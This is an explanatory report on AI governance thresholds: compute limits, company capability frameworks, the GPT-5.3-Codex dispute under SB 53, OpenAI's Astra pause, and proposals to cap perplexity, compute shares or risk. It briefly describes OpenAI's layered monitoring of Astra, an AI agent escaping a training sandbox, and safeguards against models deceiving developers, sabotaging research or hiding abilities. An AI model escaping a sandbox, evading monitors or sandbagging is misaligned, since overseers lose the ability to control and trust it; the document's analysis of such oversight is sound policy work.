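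The range of two to six is safer, though it may be too low for the leading companies. These companies keep their compute secret, and if outsiders have been overestimating it, as McCandlish says, they have also been underestimating how efficiently the companies train.

Compute thresholds may last longer if algorithmic progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Two of these could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM design and is now used in nearly all language models, and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from scaling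 up. If so, a company with a small, fixed budget gains less from new algorithms than the yearly rates suggest, and a low threshold stays useful for longer than a high one.

Compute still accounts for much of the growth in AI developers' effective resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks that growth into cheaper hardware (1.5-fold a year), larger investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold), which multiply to about 11-fold. Measured in doublings, algorithms supply 1.6 of the 3.5 each year, or 45%. At the paper's higher estimate of 6-fold for algorithms, they supply 58%. If single training runs grew as fast as the hardware behind them, a rule that counts operations would therefore miss about half of the growth. The McCandlish disclosure suggests that Anthropic's training runs have grown more slowly than that, in which case the rule would miss a larger share of that company's growth.

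Falling compute needs matter more for a ban than for a disclosure law. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a ban on dangerous training runs would have to lower its compute limit as algorithms improved, until those runs could be done on computers too small and numerous to monitor. If compute needs fell 3-fold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, after about four years. If they fell 10-fold each year, it would reach that limit in two years.

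backslashN read McCandlish's statement as bad news for such agreements for this reason, and worried that the danger might already be close. Nesov was less alarmed. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, he reasoned, and the algorithms discovered since then are worth about a factor of three, matching it would still take 10²⁶. His numbers are guesses, and the answer depends on which ability a treaty is meant to prevent.

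For laws like California's, the disclosure weakens the argument for raising the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated had been growing about fivefold a year. Some of the most advanced models are now below 10²⁶, so a legislature that wants to cover them needs a lower threshold. But a lower threshold also covers older and weaker models. xAI's Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times as much as most of the Claude models of 2026, so any threshold low enough to cover those models also covers Grok 3.

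## Capability thresholds and proposed caps on AI ability

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers safeguards, reporting or a halt. It is based on what a model can do, not on the number of operations used to train it. AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds in use in 2026 for themselves. Since January, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so a company can now break the law by ignoring a threshold it set itself.

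### From a named danger to a safeguard

A company sets up a capability threshold in four steps.

1. It names a danger, such as a model that helps people without specialist training make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The company measures how much the model raises their success rate.
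3. It describes the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious.
4. It commits itself to a response, such as filters on the public version, tighter security or a halt to training.

A test produces a score, but capability levels are usually described in words, so somebody has to decide whether the score matches the description. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed unaided and 40 of 100 succeed with the model. The company has no formula for deciding whether that is enough help to count. The scores are also uncertain, since a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

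OpenAI's models improved quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework. But OpenAI defines High by what an attacker could do with the model, so no particular score qualifies a model as High.

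### Which lines are numbers

The table shows how much of each threshold is numeric. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Company | Danger | Numbers in the line | What remains a judgement |
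|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | None | Whether the model helps people with basic technical training "significantly" |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | Rough ones: a team with millions of dollars, skills that only hundreds of people have | Whether the model can stand in for those specialists |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by a model | None | Whether sabotage is plausible |
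| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Cost within a factor of 5, or progress at twice the rate | Whether AI caused the speed-up |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (Critical level) | None | Whether the model can attack many well-defended systems unaided |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (Critical level) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | What counts as a generation |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | None | Whether the model can do a research team's work at a roughly comparable cost |

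Most of the numbers concern AI research, where companies can compare a model's work with their own staff's. Anthropic's threshold has two versions, and it is reached if either one is met. The first requires that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost.

Under the second, AI progress runs at twice its normal rate. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

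This is the most exact threshold in the three frameworks, but it is hard to apply. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI, which it can't observe once its researchers use AI every day. Economists who study bunching have the same problem when they estimate how many firms of each size there would be without a rule.

For the rest, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a model is safe. Earlier versions attached fixed sets of safeguards to fixed levels. In Kaplow's terms, the company has moved from a rule towards a standard. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. Montana had a similar problem when 190 officers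 each decided what speed was reasonable.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group argued that a model at that level needed special safeguards to keep it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

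OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The quoted phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI released with the model, which was meant to clarify wording the company called ambiguous.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework written before the dispute, partly supports each side. It lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) among those that High cyber ability triggers when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, but adds "probably". A careful reader had therefore found the wording unclear, though that reader's best guess was closer to the Midas Project's interpretation than to OpenAI's.

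OpenAI's reading also made its exemption depend on long-range autonomy, an ability that the company could not measure well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 framework separated dangers with established safety protocols from "research categories", where understanding is limited or tests are inadequate. Long-range autonomy was a research category. Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to assess it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

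A threshold with two conditions is generally easier to escape than a threshold with one. Under the 2022 chip rule, Nvidia only had to lower one of two figures, which it did by slowing the links between chips. OpenAI did not have to change its model, because the second condition came from how it interpreted its own text.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law demands little, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, and only has to follow it and not lie about it.

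### What OpenAI paused for Astra

OpenAI's framework had a larger effect in August. On the 7th the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person's help:

- find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them
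- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cites preliminary tests and expert opinions, and says it was still assessing the model. It nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

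Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two main reasons, the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach of the month before, and added that its research was moving fast, so the threshold alone cannot explain the pause in training.

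Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The later Astra finding led OpenAI to hold work on Astra to the strictest security requirements, which left a significant number of jobs paused in mid-August. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, while for other advanced models it required monitoring only in reinforcement learning and tests.

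The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a job running on 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 more.

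By November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models on the market. The threshold made Astra more expensive to develop and probably delayed it, but the developer adjusted and still released it. A lasting 20% charge on computing, however, would be a more serious constraint than the paperwork that compute thresholds require.

The next pause came in September, when OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That pause did not depend on a capability threshold.

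### Companies that rewrite their own lines

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. When American carmakers wanted the 1975 exhaust limits delayed, they had to persuade the EPA at public hearings, and later Congress. Under SB 53, an AI company that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the thresholds more precise. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The July 2026 version has no entry-level threshold, only one that is met when models can replace the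 entire research staff or double the pace of progress, though Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed the consequences of reaching a capability threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers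 are doing the same.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read this as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable. Carmakers and banks have long made the same argument against national limits stricter than those abroad. A threshold with no promised consequence can still inform the public, but it no longer constrains the company that set it.

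OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. The forum post on the 2025 version noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model, so the company had to settle much of its response to Astra when the case arose. Revising the framework after such an experience may well improve it. But the freedom to revise also lets a company relax a threshold that becomes expensive to keep, and outsiders can rarely tell which has happened until they see the next model.

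### Perplexity

The frameworks differ between companies, so they cannot easily serve as a common limit. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which every developer already computes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that perplexity measures how well that process has worked.

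In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. To measure its perplexity, developers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a test text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Their natural logarithms sum to −4.61, so the loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2. On average, that is about the same uncertainty as choosing between three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 50%, 50%, 80% and 20% would have a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

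According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a count of operations, which is that it reflects gains in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that finds a more efficient algorithm gets a lower loss from the same compute, so a limit on loss would cover the efficient Claude models that fall below 10²⁶ operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

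But two companies' scores are hard to compare. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, and the loss is an average per token. If another model treated the same test text as three longer tokens and predicted the whole text equally well, giving it the same probability, its loss would be 1.54 instead of 1.15. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not the effect of each company's choice of test text. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that OpenAI's curve may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

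More fundamentally, anyone setting a limit cannot tell from a loss figure which abilities a model will have. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Exhaust limits did not have this problem, because doctors could study how carbon monoxide affects people before Congress chose a figure.

### The proposal of 30 November

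Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI developers to agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while companies keep improving AI. Under two principles summarised by Constantin, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the common measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ", and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

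The proposal defines one of the five parts of a threshold rule, the metric, and gives a general idea of who would be covered. It does not specify the value of the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful developers do not fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The same difficulty led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

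### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives the scores Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's overall measure of ability.

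| Model | Loss compared with o3 | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | – | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and could do far more.

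Kaplan's second objection is that companies can game the measure. A developer could, with almost no extra effort, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic says that it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The admission reflects badly on Anthropic, which makes the concern more credible.

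Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning is strong because it uses OpenAI's own models and loss figures. But most of it comes from a period when pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2, so loss may now be a better guide than it was in 2024. The two companies' positions are also closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", while Kaplan wants developers to track loss alongside the ability of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

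Car regulation has already produced each of the problems that Kaplan fears. Carmakers put technical progress into horsepower, which fuel-economy limits did not measure, as AI developers might put theirs into reinforcement learning. They also prepared cars specially to score well on the European test, whereas AI developers under a cap would want to score badly. Europe's CO2 limit favoured diesel engines despite their nitrogen oxide emissions, much as a limit on loss would favour a kind of training that Kaplan considers riskier.

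The EU responded with tougher tests, and the equivalent for AI would be to measure finished models. Outsiders are less likely to catch an AI company cheating, though. Outside researchers could measure what Volkswagen's cars emitted on the road, but usually only the AI company can measure a model's loss before reinforcement learning, because companies rarely release that version.

### Caps on use, time and risk

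Other proposals avoid measuring ability with a single number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four options for American regulation. It was a response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Lifland and colleagues describe their ideas as tentative, the product of about a week's work.

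The simplest option proposed is a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

The next option would control how companies divide their computing. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, whose code and results it would have to publish. A company with a million chips would then have at most 50,000 left for everything else, including training better models. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little by disguising valuable work as safety if competitors could read it. The government would adjust the percentages as AI ability changed, tracking it with a combined index based partly on private tests, which are harder to game.

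These percentages are ratios, and European banks showed that firms can satisfy a ratio by changing the denominator. An AI company that doubled its chips to two million to serve more customers would have 100,000 left for training. Lifland and colleagues' plan to adjust the percentages addresses this only if officials act quickly.

Instead of using the percentages, the government could limit which models companies use to automate their own research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished on 1 December 2026 could not do AI research until September 2027. The delay would slow progress and also postpone when models can sabotage research or pass their own aims on to their successors.

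Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something similar. According to 凤凰网, he wants companies to wait for a period after training a new model before using frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among Amodei's principles for legislation a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

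A date is much harder to dispute than a level of ability, so a waiting period avoids most of the arguments that surrounded GPT-5.3-Codex, but it creates others. Developers keep adjusting models after the main training run, so a rule would have to define when a model is finished. Auditors would have to tell AI research from ordinary programming, even though much of that research consists of writing code. A company would also have a reason to finish models earlier, even if more work would improve them, to start the nine months sooner.

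Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors. As an example, they suggest requiring that a company's work carry less than a 1% chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe each month. That would allow a risk of up to 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), so the period a limit covers matters a great deal. Unlike a compute threshold or a perplexity cap, such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer method that needs ten times as much compute. But it relies entirely on the assessors' judgement, and Lifland and colleagues concede that it would be more vulnerable than their other options to a malicious or incompetent government.
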